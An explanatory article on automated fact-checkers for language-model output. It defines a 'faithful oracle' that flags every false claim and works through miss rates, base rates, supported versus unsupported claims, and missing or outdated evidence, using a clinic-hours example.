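# Faithful oracles for fact-checking language-model claims: when a missing flag can be taken to mean that a claim is not false

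## How an automated fact-checker reaches a verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true, usually by comparing it with trusted documents. Much of the recent work deals with text from large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. These programs produce fluent sentences whether or not the sentences are true, and the untrue or unsupported ones are usually called hallucinations. Checking claims by hand is expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had professional annotators verify eleven language models' answers to questions about misleading stories on Japanese social media. This cost about 7.50 US dollars per claim, or about 85 dollars for an average answer of 11.3 claims.

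The obvious remedy is to have another program check the claims. The checker takes a claim (a single statement that can be true or false) and a context (whatever the claim has to agree with), and returns a score or a verdict. If the score is bad enough, the claim gets a flag. People and other programs then act on the unflagged claims. This is safe if the checker is a faithful oracle, meaning roughly that it flags every claim that is false relative to its context.

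### From an answer to a flag

Suppose a clinic posts the notice "open 9 to 17, Monday to Friday" on its door. A patient asks the clinic's chat assistant about coming in early, and the assistant replies, "The clinic opens at 8, but on Tuesday it opens at 9. It has parking."

Most checkers would take this reply through the same few steps, which *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) lists as claim extraction, evidence retrieval and verdict. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes much the same design in FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, standard tools for rating the accuracy of long answers.

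Extraction turns the reply into separate claims:

- The clinic opens at 9 on Tuesday. (True, going by the notice.)
- The clinic opens at 8. (False.)
- The clinic has parking. (The notice doesn't settle it.)

A language model usually does this, and it has to do more than split the text at full stops. In the procedure Niwa and colleagues used, the model also replaces pronouns with names (so "it" becomes "the clinic"), restores times and comparisons that the sentence left out, and rewrites whatever is too vague to check. This step can go wrong. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, illustrate it with the sentence "Earth is a blue, flat star", which they break into "Earth is blue", "Earth is a star" and, by a slip, "Earth is round". In a live system, that slip would replace the false claim "Earth is flat" with a true one before any checking began.

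The checker then needs evidence. In the clinic example, somebody has already supplied the only evidence, which is the notice. Often the system has to search for it. For the Japanese answers, a language model wrote a keyword query for each claim, a search engine returned its top 30 results, and the researchers kept up to ten pages per claim from a list of 1,397 vetted web domains. The annotators relied on only 667 of the 10,011 different pages. Company assistants instead search a private store of documents and pass on the passages that match best. If the search returns the opening hours of a different clinic, the checker will compare the claim with those hours.

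Then a model compares each claim with the evidence and gives it a falsity score from 0 to 1. Suppose the scores are 0.03 for "opens at 9 on Tuesday", 0.96 for "opens at 8" and 0.60 for the parking claim. With the threshold τ at 0.7, the checker flags only "opens at 8", but lowering τ to 0.5 makes it flag the parking claim too.

Many real checkers score support instead of falsity, so a lower score means a claim is less well supported. AWS's manual page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a cloud-service filter that scores how well a response is grounded in, or supported by, its source. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a verifier that returns the probability that each small fact is supported. Subtracting such a score from 1 gives only a rough falsity score, because support can be low either when the evidence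 contradicts the claim or when it doesn't cover the subject.

### Supported, contradicted, not enough information

Most researchers use three verdicts to keep those two cases apart. The scheme owes a lot to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), for which annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and other annotators labeled each one as supported, refuted or "not enough info". A claim is supported if the evidence gives strong reason to believe it, and contradicted (or refuted) if the evidence gives stronger reason to think it false. Every other claim is labeled not enough information. Each of the three clinic claims gets a different verdict.

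Deciding between "contradicted" and "not enough information" is harder than it looks. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", checked against a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. Annotators were instructed to choose "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships, although most people would call the claim refuted. They were to call it refuted only on more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship.

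*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia-style text that a language model wrote from memory, includes a similar rule in its checker's instructions. If the evidence gives a founding date of 1920, a claim of 1850 is refuted. If the evidence never mentions the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient", not "refuted". Without this rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a naive checker treats missing evidence as refutation and inflates the count of false claims.

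Cases like the parking claim are common. Of the 1,913 claims in the Japanese data, the annotators found 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 without enough information either way. The other 175 were uncheckable statements such as opinions. The search found at least one candidate page for all but two claims.

Many systems nevertheless reduce the three verdicts to two, in different ways. *TRUE* (2022), a re-evaluation of methods for testing whether one text is consistent with another, counts supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. AWS likewise treats any new information in a response as ungrounded. Under that rule, the parking claim fails along with "opens at 8". A checker that looks only for contradictions would pass the parking claim.

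When a checker makes no mistakes, a missing flag under the strict rule means that the context supports the claim. Under the lenient rule, it means only that nothing in the context rules the claim out, which gives the reader almost no information in the parking example.

### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

Two main kinds of program compare a claim with the evidence. The older kind is a classifier trained for textual entailment, also called natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The classifier is trained on many labelled pairs of texts and learns to label new ones. Thorne and colleagues used such a classifier as the last step of their pipeline, but their claims labelled "not enough info" had no evidence attached, so there were no pairs to train on. They created the missing pairs by matching those claims with a sentence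 from the closest-matching Wikipedia page or with a random sentence.

The other kind is a general language model instructed to act as a judge. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, part of the manual for its NeMo Guardrails software, prints the full instruction, which is only a few lines long. The model must answer yes or no to whether a "hypothesis" (the assistant's answer) is grounded in and entailed by the "evidence", ignoring outside knowledge. The software reports the result as a number between 0.0 and 1.0, which NVIDIA says is only for consistency with other methods that return a score.

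Prompting needs no training data, and the rules can be changed by adding a sentence to the instructions, as with the rule about missing evidence in *LLMpedia*. But prompting works only if the model follows the instructions. NVIDIA warns about this and suggests using a purpose-built model where a general one proves unreliable. Its software supports AlignScore, a scoring model built on the language model RoBERTa, and Lynx, a hallucination detector from the company Patronus AI.

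Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) raise a different worry about language models as judges in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. Because the judge is the same sort of program as the writer, it may accept a wrong passage that sounds confident too. They work for a software company and are presenting its layered alternative, but the worry doesn't depend on their product.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

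A checker can fail by leaving a false claim unflagged (a miss) or by flagging a true one (a false alarm). OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documents a filter that compares an assistant's text with a customer's documents and raises a flag when its confidence that something is wrong reaches a set threshold. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7.

OpenAI tested the filter on 300 statements, using financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford as the context. The filings contradicted or failed to support 150 of the statements. The other 150 either had support or contained nothing to check. With the default model, at a setting that catches 95% of the bad statements, 78.9% of the flags were correct. Working back from those two percentages gives roughly this table, in which "false" covers both contradicted and unsupported:

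| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| **False (150)** | 143 caught | 7 misses |
| **True or nothing to check (150)** | 38 false alarms | 112 correctly passed |

The miss rate, β, is the share of false claims that the checker fails to flag, here 7 out of 150, or about 5%. The false-alarm rate, α, is the share of true claims that it flags, here 38 out of 150, or about 25%. The base rate, π, is the share of all claims that are false, which is 50% here because OpenAI built the test that way.

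The chance that an unflagged claim is false is 7 out of 119, about 6%. This is easy to confuse with β, which is a different quantity. The two figures are close here only because of how the test was put together, and they differ more as the base rate changes.

Suppose the checker keeps a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, but now works on 1,000 claims of which one in five is false. It catches 190 of the 200 false claims and misses 10. It also flags 200 of the 800 true ones. More than half of its flags are now wrong, while only 10 of the 610 unflagged claims are false, less than 2%. The checker hasn't changed at all. (Whether the two rates would really stay put on a different kind of text is another matter.)

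The base rate depends on which claims count as bad. In the Japanese data, 21% of the claims that the annotators could decide were false. If claims without enough information also count as bad, as they would under OpenAI's filter, the figure rises to 47%. Both figures probably overstate the problem for current models, because the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the questions were about stories already known to mislead people.

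### Where checkers are in use

The most visible use of automated fact-checkers is to filter answers from assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look things up in a set of documents before answering. Răduță and colleagues say the mainstream pattern of 2026 is to combine this technique with a judge that blocks or retries any answer scoring below a threshold.

The AWS filter is a typical product. Its manual gives the example of a bank whose documents list 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the card's transaction charge, and the assistant answers 23.99%. The answer counts as ungrounded because the number, though in the source, is for a different fee. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.7, the filter blocks every response that scores below that.

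These products also differ in what happens when the check breaks down. If the judging model in NVIDIA's software runs out of room before it reaches a verdict, the software returns a score of 0.0 and blocks the answer. If the model behind OpenAI's filter produces garbled output, the filter reports no flag and a confidence of 0.0, along with an error message. A program that reads only the flag would then treat an unchecked claim as one that passed.

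Researchers also use checkers to score models on benchmarks, typically by the number or share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the same checking pipeline to verify claims when building a model's training data and later to score all the models on the benchmarks. An error that the pipeline makes consistently could therefore enter the training data and go unnoticed in the scores.

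In reinforcement learning, the checker's output becomes the reward that a model learns to maximise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two such rewards from earlier work. The first is a continuous score from VeriScore, which checks each claim in an answer against retrieved evidence. This reward also includes terms for detail and relevance, so that the model can't score well by writing almost nothing. The second depends on a single yes-or-no check of whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. The parking claim would pass the yes-or-no check but earn no credit as a verified claim under the VeriScore reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the standard checkers are too slow and costly to run at every step of training.

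### Why people say "oracle"

Turing (1938) introduced the word "oracle" to computing in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He imagined a machine that, at certain points in its work, refers a yes-or-no question to "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems" and continues according to the answer. He called this means an oracle and said of its nature only that it "cannot be a machine". Turing showed that a machine with this help still cannot determine in general whether machines of its own kind go on printing digits forever.

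In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers any question of some fixed type correctly and in a single step. Computer scientists use it to work out what would follow if that type of question were no obstacle. Thorne and colleagues did something similar in what they called oracle experiments. They replaced parts of their pipeline with the human annotators' answers and found that the hardest part was picking out the sentences that contain the evidence.

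People who write about fact-checkers borrow the word "oracle" for the same reason. By assuming a correct checker, they can study what a filter or a training method built on it would achieve without first solving fact-checking. Cryptographers do this too. They prove that a protocol is secure by assuming that one of its components is a perfectly random function, a "random oracle", and then run the protocol with an ordinary hash function instead. The proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit quirks of the real hash function. Similarly, a proof that assumes a perfect checker doesn't protect against the false claims that a real checker misses.

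## What it means for a checker to be a faithful oracle

A faithful oracle never lets a false claim pass. To put that exactly, write C for the context, c for a claim, s(c, C) for the falsity score that the checker gives the claim, and τ for the threshold. The checker is faithful with respect to C if

> s(c, C) ≥ τ for every claim c that is false relative to C.

This is a working definition, since "faithful oracle" doesn't seem to have a standard one. It applies "faithful" to the checker, while writers on language models more often apply it to answers. In *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, faithfulness measures whether the available evidence supports the claims in a response, and a faithful response can still be incorrect.

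If every false claim scores at least τ, then a claim that scores below τ can't be false. This follows by contraposition, which makes "if false, then flagged" equivalent to "if not flagged, then not false". This equivalence lets a person or a program accept unflagged claims without reading the evidence.

In the clinic example, the notice contradicts only one claim, "the clinic opens at 8". The checker flagged it, with a score of 0.96 against a threshold of 0.7. This doesn't prove that the checker is faithful, because a faithful checker must flag every false claim that anyone could put to it. A single miss, such as a score of 0.69 for the false claim "the clinic closes at 18", would show that it isn't faithful, but no sample of claims can prove that it is.

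The definition requires very little of the score. A checker that gave every false claim 0.71 would be faithful at a threshold of 0.7, even if its scores were badly calibrated (out of line with how often claims are false). A faithful checker stays faithful when the threshold is lowered. The highest threshold that works is the lowest score that any false claim gets.

### Published assumptions of the same form

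*Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) comes closest to this definition. Its method filters a language model's text as the model writes it. At each step, an oracle marks every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as safe or unsafe, and the method picks the most likely safe one. The oracle is "sound" if text that agrees with a knowledge base still agrees after any token marked safe is added. A sound oracle therefore rejects every token that would break the agreement. This is the faithfulness condition with tokens in place of claims and a yes or no in place of a score. Since the empty text agrees with the knowledge base and each step preserves the agreement, it follows by induction that the finished text agrees too.

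The weak spot is the link between the oracle and the knowledge base. Alpay and Alakkad define a text as knowledge-consistent if the oracle approved every step of it, and add that this is "equivalently" a matter of the text lying in the knowledge base. For a real checker, that equivalence is exactly what is in doubt. They concede as much later, noting that if the oracle has a blind spot, a text can pass the checks while contradicting the knowledge base. (Their accuracy figures come from a worked numerical example, so they aren't evidence about any real checker.)

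*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that its oracle returns the ground-truth label, and so is right about correct answers as well as incorrect ones. A cheap verifier accepts an answer, rejects it or sends it to this oracle, which costs more to use.

Another approach is to make the oracle right by definition. In *BEAVER* (2025), a method for verifying language models, the oracle is the requirement itself, written as a yes-or-no function that a computer can always evaluate. This works for a rule about the format of an answer, but for the clinic's opening hours somebody would first have to write a function that decides what is true about them. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) assumes a "binary entailment oracle" that decides whether a reference text entails a model's output.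 The paper allows any definition of entailment, including the verdict of an automated fact-checker. Under that definition the fact-checker can't be wrong, but the guarantee is then about its verdicts rather than the reference text.

Some researchers use the word "oracle" without assuming that the checker is accurate. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses "oracle model" for a language model whose prompt describes it as an expert fact-checker.

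In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues survey ways of getting one in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Yoo, in *TEST ORACLES Formal Definitions and Classifications*, defines a probabilistic oracle as a function that returns a number from 0 to 1, and defines its soundness against a yes-or-no ground truth. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls an oracle "authoritative" only if it is always correct, and treats the oracles that testers normally use as heuristics, which sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

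*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write or act as test oracles, and asks what a person could point to when defending a verdict. Its example is a program that has to recognise that 1900 was not a leap year. An oracle could get this from a written rule or from a language model's memory, and the verdict would look the same, but only the written rule can be inspected. Just over half of the studies reach a verdict with no written specification. For a fact-checker, the context C serves as the specification. A checker without a context cannot be a faithful oracle, because "false relative to C" then has no meaning.

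### Flagging everything

Any checker is faithful if its threshold is 0. It flags "opens at 8", but it also flags "opens at 9 on Tuesday" and every other claim. A missing flag would still mean that a claim is not false, but the checker never leaves a claim unflagged.

The definition permits this because it places no condition on true claims. Some real checkers are deliberately designed to err in the same direction. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people and models judge summaries, prints a checker prompt that includes the guideline, "Be conservative: when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." This should reduce misses but increase false alarms.

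The writer of the claims can also exploit a one-sided standard by saying less. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) measured a milder case on data with a complete list of the relevant facts. Among the leading models, the one with the highest share of supported claims covered only 46% of those facts, and the ranking of models changed when the score included coverage.

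A useful checker has to meet a two-sided condition by scoring every true claim below every false one. The operator can then set the threshold at the lowest score of any false claim, and the checker will flag all the false claims and none of the true ones. In the clinic example, "opens at 9 on Tuesday" scored 0.03 and "opens at 8" scored 0.96, so any threshold above 0.03 and up to 0.96 separates them. Suppose the Tuesday claim had instead scored 0.97, perhaps because the checker didn't account for the word "Tuesday". The checker could still be faithful at 0.7, but no threshold would flag "opens at 8" without also flagging the Tuesday claim.

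A checker can instead guarantee that its rejections are correct. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tests language models' translations of planning problems into mathematics for a solver. The tests change some of the inputs, run the solver again and look for results that no correct translation could produce. A failed test proves that the translation is wrong, but a pass doesn't prove that it is right. As the paper puts it, "Silence is never claimed to certify correctness." The word "sound" therefore refers to trustworthy approvals in *Truth-Aware Decoding* but trustworthy rejections in this paper, and only the first kind of soundness lets a reader take a missing flag to mean that a claim is not false.

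### False or merely unsupported

The parking claim scored 0.60, and the notice doesn't mention parking. Whether the checker is faithful at 0.7 depends on what "false relative to C" covers. If it covers only claims the notice contradicts, the parking claim isn't false, so the checker didn't miss a false claim by leaving it unflagged. If it covers every claim the notice doesn't support, the parking claim is false, and the checker is not faithful because it didn't flag it.

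Contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones, so a checker that catches every unsupported claim also catches every contradicted claim. A checker that catches every contradicted claim may still miss some unsupported ones.

Many published prompts use the broader reading, as the AWS filter does. The prompts in *Listen to the Context* (2025), which is about answering climate questions, and *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reject any claim the context doesn't support, even if the context doesn't contradict it. The fact-checking component in *Truth-Aware Decoding* uses the narrower reading. It blocks claims that conflict with the retrieved facts and approves all others.

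*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) illustrates how much a checker's miss rate can depend on which reading is used. Its automated pipeline compared 98,020 claims from Google's AI-written search summaries with the pages that the summaries cited. A cited page contradicted 2.66% of the claims, and no cited page mentioned another 6.98%. A checker that caught all of the contradicted claims and none of the unmentioned ones would have a miss rate of zero on the narrower reading, which counts only contradicted claims as bad, and 72% (6.98 out of 9.64) on the broader reading, which counts both kinds.

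### Weaker conditions

Few people would claim that a general-purpose checker catches every false sentence in the language. The mildest way to weaken the condition is to require the checker to catch only every false claim that an opponent could choose, where an opponent is a person or program trying to get a falsehood past it. If the opponent can write anything, this is no weaker than the original definition. Suppose, though, that the clinic's assistant can only fill in the blanks in "The clinic opens at [hour] on [day]", using whole hours. There are 168 possible claims, so the clinic's staff could test the checker on all of them. If it flags every false one, a missing flag means that the claim is not false, even when the opponent has studied the checker.

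A weaker condition lets the checker miss false claims, but limits the chance of missing each one to at most δ. This chance has to come from random choices in the checking itself. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove such a limit for a person who questions a language model, given bounds on how often each check goes wrong. In one of their examples, a conference schedule must meet a fixed number of requirements, and a reviewer picks one at random to check. A schedule with a conflict then has a known minimum chance of failing the check, whatever the model argues.

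Many checkers are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same score to the same claim and context. Such a checker misses a given false claim either every time or never. If its chance of missing each false claim must be below 100%, that chance must be zero, so this weaker condition is equivalent to requiring no misses at all.

Repetition is a problem when the checking is random. If a checker misses a particular false claim 5% of the time, and someone can resubmit the claim for independent checks, the chance that the claim gets through at least once first exceeds one half at the fourteenth attempt.

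*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how an oracle's own failures weaken a guarantee. Its method tests whether a formal mathematical statement matches the informal original by putting a series of small questions to Lean, a program that checks proofs. With a limit of 30 seconds, Lean fails to settle about 7% of the questions that it should be able to prove. Each question lowers the guaranteed chance of detecting a mismatch by about 7 percentage points, so fifteen questions leave no guarantee, although the actual chance of detection may be much better. The method also always misses a type of mismatch that leaves every answer unchanged, and one such type is enough to rule out a useful limit on the chance of missing any given error.

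A limit on the average miss rate, β, over some distribution of claims is even weaker. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee is also an average one, but it applies to whole outputs. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) also bounds an average, the expected false discovery rate (the share of errors among the items a system selects).

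A checker with a low average miss rate can still miss every false claim of a particular kind. Suppose 5% of the false claims in a test are about Tuesdays, and the checker misses all of those but catches the rest. Its miss rate on the test is 5%, but an opponent who writes only about Tuesdays will get every false claim past it.

This table shows which conclusions each condition supports:

| Conclusion | No misses on claims an opponent could choose | Chance of a miss at most δ for each false claim | Average miss rate at most β |
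|---|---|---|---|
| This unflagged claim isn't false | Yes | No | No |
| An opponent's false claim gets through a single check with a chance of at most δ | Yes, with δ = 0 | Yes | No |
| In ordinary use, the expected share of false claims that get through is at most β | Yes, with β = 0 | Yes, with β = δ | Yes, if the mix of false claims stays the same |

Once misses are possible, none of these limits determines how likely an unflagged claim is to be false, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of claims reaching the checker that are false. If every claim that reaches the checker is false, then every unflagged claim is false too, however low the miss rate.

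### What a missing flag is worth when some claims slip through

Suppose a share π of all claims are false. The checker misses a share β of those, so false claims that pass make up πβ of the total. The other 1 − π of the claims are true, and the checker passes all but a share α of them, which adds (1 − π)(1 − α). The false share of the passed claims is therefore

> πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)).

If the base rate of false claims is 10%, the miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, then out of 1,000 claims, 100 are false and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 true claims, 855 pass. So 20 of the 875 unflagged claims are false, or 2.3%, which is well below the base rate even though the checker misses one false claim in five.

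With the same checker, only 0.2% of unflagged claims are false when the base rate of false claims is 1%, but 17% are false when the base rate is 50%.

The checker's effect is easier to see in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a claim is false are π to 1 − π. A missing flag multiplies those odds by β / (1 − α), which is about 0.21 in the example. If β is zero and at least some true claims pass, the odds after a missing flag are zero whatever the base rate, so the definition of a faithful oracle doesn't need to mention π or α. A checker that flags claims at random passes the same share of false and true claims, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and a missing flag carries no information.

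False alarms also make a missing flag less trustworthy. If the false-alarm rate in the example rises from 5% to 50% and the miss rate stays at 20%, the checker passes only 450 true claims alongside the same 20 false ones. The false share of the unflagged claims rises from 2.3% to 4.3%. A stricter prompt therefore makes a missing flag more trustworthy only if it reduces misses enough to offset the additional true claims it flags.

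As in the Japanese data, the base rate depends on whether unsupported claims count as false. With the Google figures as base rates and the same 20% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate, 0.6% of the unflagged claims are false if only contradicted claims count as false, and 2.2% are false if unmentioned claims count too.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a case in which a missing flag was far more reliable than a flag. The checker compared each claim with five short passages from heart-disease guidelines. Experts judged 95% of the claims it accepted to be clinically correct. Of the claims it refuted, only 44.7% to 50.6% were real hallucinations. Most of the refuted claims were worded in a way that shifted a threshold or the scope of a recommendation, and the paper argues that such cases need careful reading.

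The checker wasn't a faithful oracle for clinical truth, since only 95% of the claims it accepted were correct. But the miss rate can't be calculated from that figure alone. If 5% of all the claims were wrong, about 95% of the claims accepted by a checker that flagged at random would also have been correct.

### The "ground truth process" in *Truthful AI*

Evans and colleagues described something similar to a faithful oracle in 2021, when they proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems. Their rule covers statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false", if it was feasible for an AI system to recognise this. They argue that a rule against false statements would be hard to apply because people often don't know what is false. In their proposal, a "ground truth process" decides whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. This process could involve experts, AI tools or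 a prediction market (where people bet on the answer).

The process judges whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. Such a statement can still be true, so the process doesn't establish the truth, despite its name. In the terms used for checkers, it compares a falsity score with a threshold that varies.

Evans and colleagues let the context set the acceptable level for several reasons. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could still be unacceptable if its wording suggested much more certainty than that. Closeness to the truth also matters, especially for vague statements such as "It will happen around 2pm." Users may want a higher standard for legal information than for television recommendations. The standard should also be able to rise over time as AI systems get better both at telling the truth and at misleading people.

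Suppose the clinic's assistant had answered, "I think it opens at 8, but check the notice on the door." The opening time is still wrong, but the answer invites much less trust. A checker with one fixed threshold will treat the two answers alike unless its score accounts for the hedge. Some of what Evans and colleagues mean by context therefore belongs in C, which includes how the claim is read. The rest, such as whether the subject is law or television, should inform the choice of τ.

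They don't assume that the process is faithful, and write that "every mechanism we can specify would make errors". They suggest marking many judgements as provisional, reviewing them continually, and letting the AI system and the people responsible for it present evidence. One reason they give is that a bad precedent could permanently deter AI systems from repeating a claim that may be true. This concern is about false alarms, which the definition of a faithful oracle does not limit.

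## What the verdict is relative to: the context

"False" has no fixed meaning until somebody names what a claim has to agree with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a language model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

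What a faithful oracle must flag also depends on the context. An oracle faithful to the supplied sentence must flag "Holmes has no address", and one faithful to the real world must flag "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street". A single oracle can be faithful to both only if it flags both claims.

### Separating the reference from the evidence

Liu and colleagues want anyone who reports hallucinations to specify three things first:

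- The reference world model, W, is whatever settles the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. Formally, it has a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible histories (instructions, earlier messages, logs) and rules for which combinations can occur.
- The view, V, is the part of W that is available for a given input x.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when two disagree.

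A truth function, T, then labels each claim c true, false or unknown, and a text counts as hallucinated if T labels at least one of its claims false. This is the narrow reading of "false", so T labels the parking claim unknown.

The rules in W can change a verdict. For example, "The clinic opens on Saturday" contradicts the notice only under a rule that the notice lists every opening day. In an example about summarising a news article, Liu and colleagues include the rule that the article is complete and authoritative.

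W can also contain far more than the view. In another example, a model given no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Its view is empty, but W still includes the official prize records, and the claim is false because Jon Fosse won.

The definition of a faithful oracle used the single letter C for the context. With these parts separated, and with E for the evidence that actually reaches the checker, the condition becomes

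> s(c, E) ≥ τ for every claim c with T(x, c) = false under W and P.

The score depends on E, but the claim's truth depends on W and P. This difference doesn't matter if E holds everything in W that bears on the claim. Otherwise, the checker has to flag some claims without seeing what makes them false.

Suppose W is the clinic's whole website and the checker receives only the page with the opening hours. Another page might have a map of the car park, or it might have the words "no parking on site". The checker's input is the same in both cases, so a deterministic checker gives the parking claim the same score. To be faithful in the second case, it must flag the claim, so it also flags the claim in the first case, where the claim is true. A checker that is faithful whatever the missing pages contain must therefore flag every claim that E leaves open. The lenient rule, which passes anything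 the evidence doesn't contradict, can't meet this condition when evidence may be missing.

### Grounded and true

A claim is grounded if the context supports it, whether or not the context is right about the world. That gives four combinations:

| | True of the clinic | Untrue of the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded in the notice** | "It opens at 9 on Tuesday", and it does | "It opens at 9 on Tuesday", but the hours changed last week |
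| **Not grounded in the notice** | "It has parking", and there is a car park | "It has parking", but there is none |

A perfect checker that uses the strict rule passes the top row and flags the bottom row. It therefore passes one untrue claim and flags one true claim, but both verdicts are right relative to the notice.

A strict checker should report a claim as unsupported when the evidence doesn't support it, even if the claim is a well-known fact and flagging it looks odd. For example, if an assistant correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but the evidence is an article about Canberra's museums that never mentions that the city is the capital, the checker should flag the answer. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes the general point that a correct answer can lack support and that evidence can support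 a false one.

Karpowicz also gives a reason to settle for checking whether evidence supports an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. Nothing inside a model can certify truth in the worst case, because truth depends on something outside the model. Checking support requires only the answer and the evidence. In his formal version, somebody first authorises a body of evidence. An answer passes if all of its content can be derived from that evidence and the question using authorised reasoning steps. He proves that a computer can carry out this check under certain assumptions, but people still have to choose the evidence.

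A reader who wants the truth therefore needs a correct context as well as a faithful checker. If 3% of the facts that an assistant takes from the clinic's documents are wrong, about 3% of the claims that pass a perfect strict checker will also be wrong, and improving the checker will not lower that figure.

### Evidence that never reaches the checker

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) sorts a fact-checking system's errors by cause, across three datasets. When the system worked from the full collections of pages, it made 90 errors on claims for which reference evidence existed:

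- In 37 cases, the reference evidence wasn't in the collection.
- In 28, it was in the collection, but the search didn't bring it up.
- In 3, a later selection step dropped it.
- In 20, the judging model had the complete evidence and still gave the wrong verdict.
- In 2, something failed in the running of the system.

In about three quarters of the errors, the judge never received the full reference evidence. In a second condition, with selected evidence, the system made 62 errors, and in 56 of them the judge had everything it needed. A test that gives the checker its evidence would therefore miss most of the failures in which the judge lacks evidence.

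When evidence is missing and the verdict is wrong, the missing evidence isn't necessarily the cause. On one dataset, accuracy fell between the two conditions at least as much for claims whose cited pages were all present as for claims with a cited page missing. The system was still right on 23 of the 60 claims with a page missing.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, deliberately removed evidence. The English part of the test has 190 claims, of which professional fact-checkers had refuted 181. The evidence was the fact-checkers' own article, after a language model had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% with this evidence and 56% after Shah deleted many of the sentences closest in meaning to the claim. Only the verdict "refuted" counted as correct, so these scores are close to the share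 of false claims that the model labelled false.

A strict checker would miss fewer false claims than the drop suggests, because the model could also answer "not enough evidence", which the strict rule treats as a flag. Earlier research that Shah cites found that incomplete evidence mainly leads to this verdict. Under the lenient rule, a false claim that gets this verdict is not flagged.

### Long documents in pieces

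Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into chunks, often a few paragraphs each, and search for the chunks that match a claim. This can separate facts that settle the claim only when taken together.

Suppose the clinic has a long handbook. Page 3 has the sentence "On Mondays the clinic moves to the Riverside building", and page 40 has "Riverside opens at 10". Together they contradict the claim "The clinic opens at 9 on Mondays", but neither does alone. A checker that compares the claim with one chunk at a time finds no contradiction, even if it makes every comparison correctly. The lenient rule therefore passes the false claim, while the strict rule flags both it and the true claim "The clinic opens at 10 on Mondays".

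The strict rule can also fail. If page 1 has the sentence "The clinic opens at 9 every weekday", that chunk on its own supports the false claim, because the exception is on other pages. The checker then isn't faithful to the handbook, even though it has read its chunk correctly.

Models sometimes answer a question even when the evidence needed to settle it is missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) tested 39 models on the same questions with two versions of a passage. One version contained the answer. In the other, a small change to the key information meant that the passage no longer settled the question, so the model should have declined to answer. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.6-27B still answered 41% of these unsettled questions when they required combining several facts and 26% when they required only one. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 39% and 20%.

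The two sets of questions differ in other ways, and answering questions isn't the same as checking claims. But the pattern fits the worry that a chunk with most of the facts may look like enough.

### Evidence that is out of date

If the clinic starts opening at 8 but the notice still lists 9, a checker that relies on the notice will flag "The clinic opens at 8" and pass "The clinic opens at 9". Under the new hours, the flag is a false alarm and the pass is a miss.

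Stored reference answers go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) took the time-sensitive questions in five widely used factuality tests and compared their stored answers with current facts. Its drift score, which measures how outdated a test's answers are, ranged from 24% to 64%. A model can lose marks for giving the up-to-date answer.

Old evidence can also override what a model already had right. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents had this effect on models answering questions. Larger models did better if they were told explicitly when the old evidence had stopped applying.

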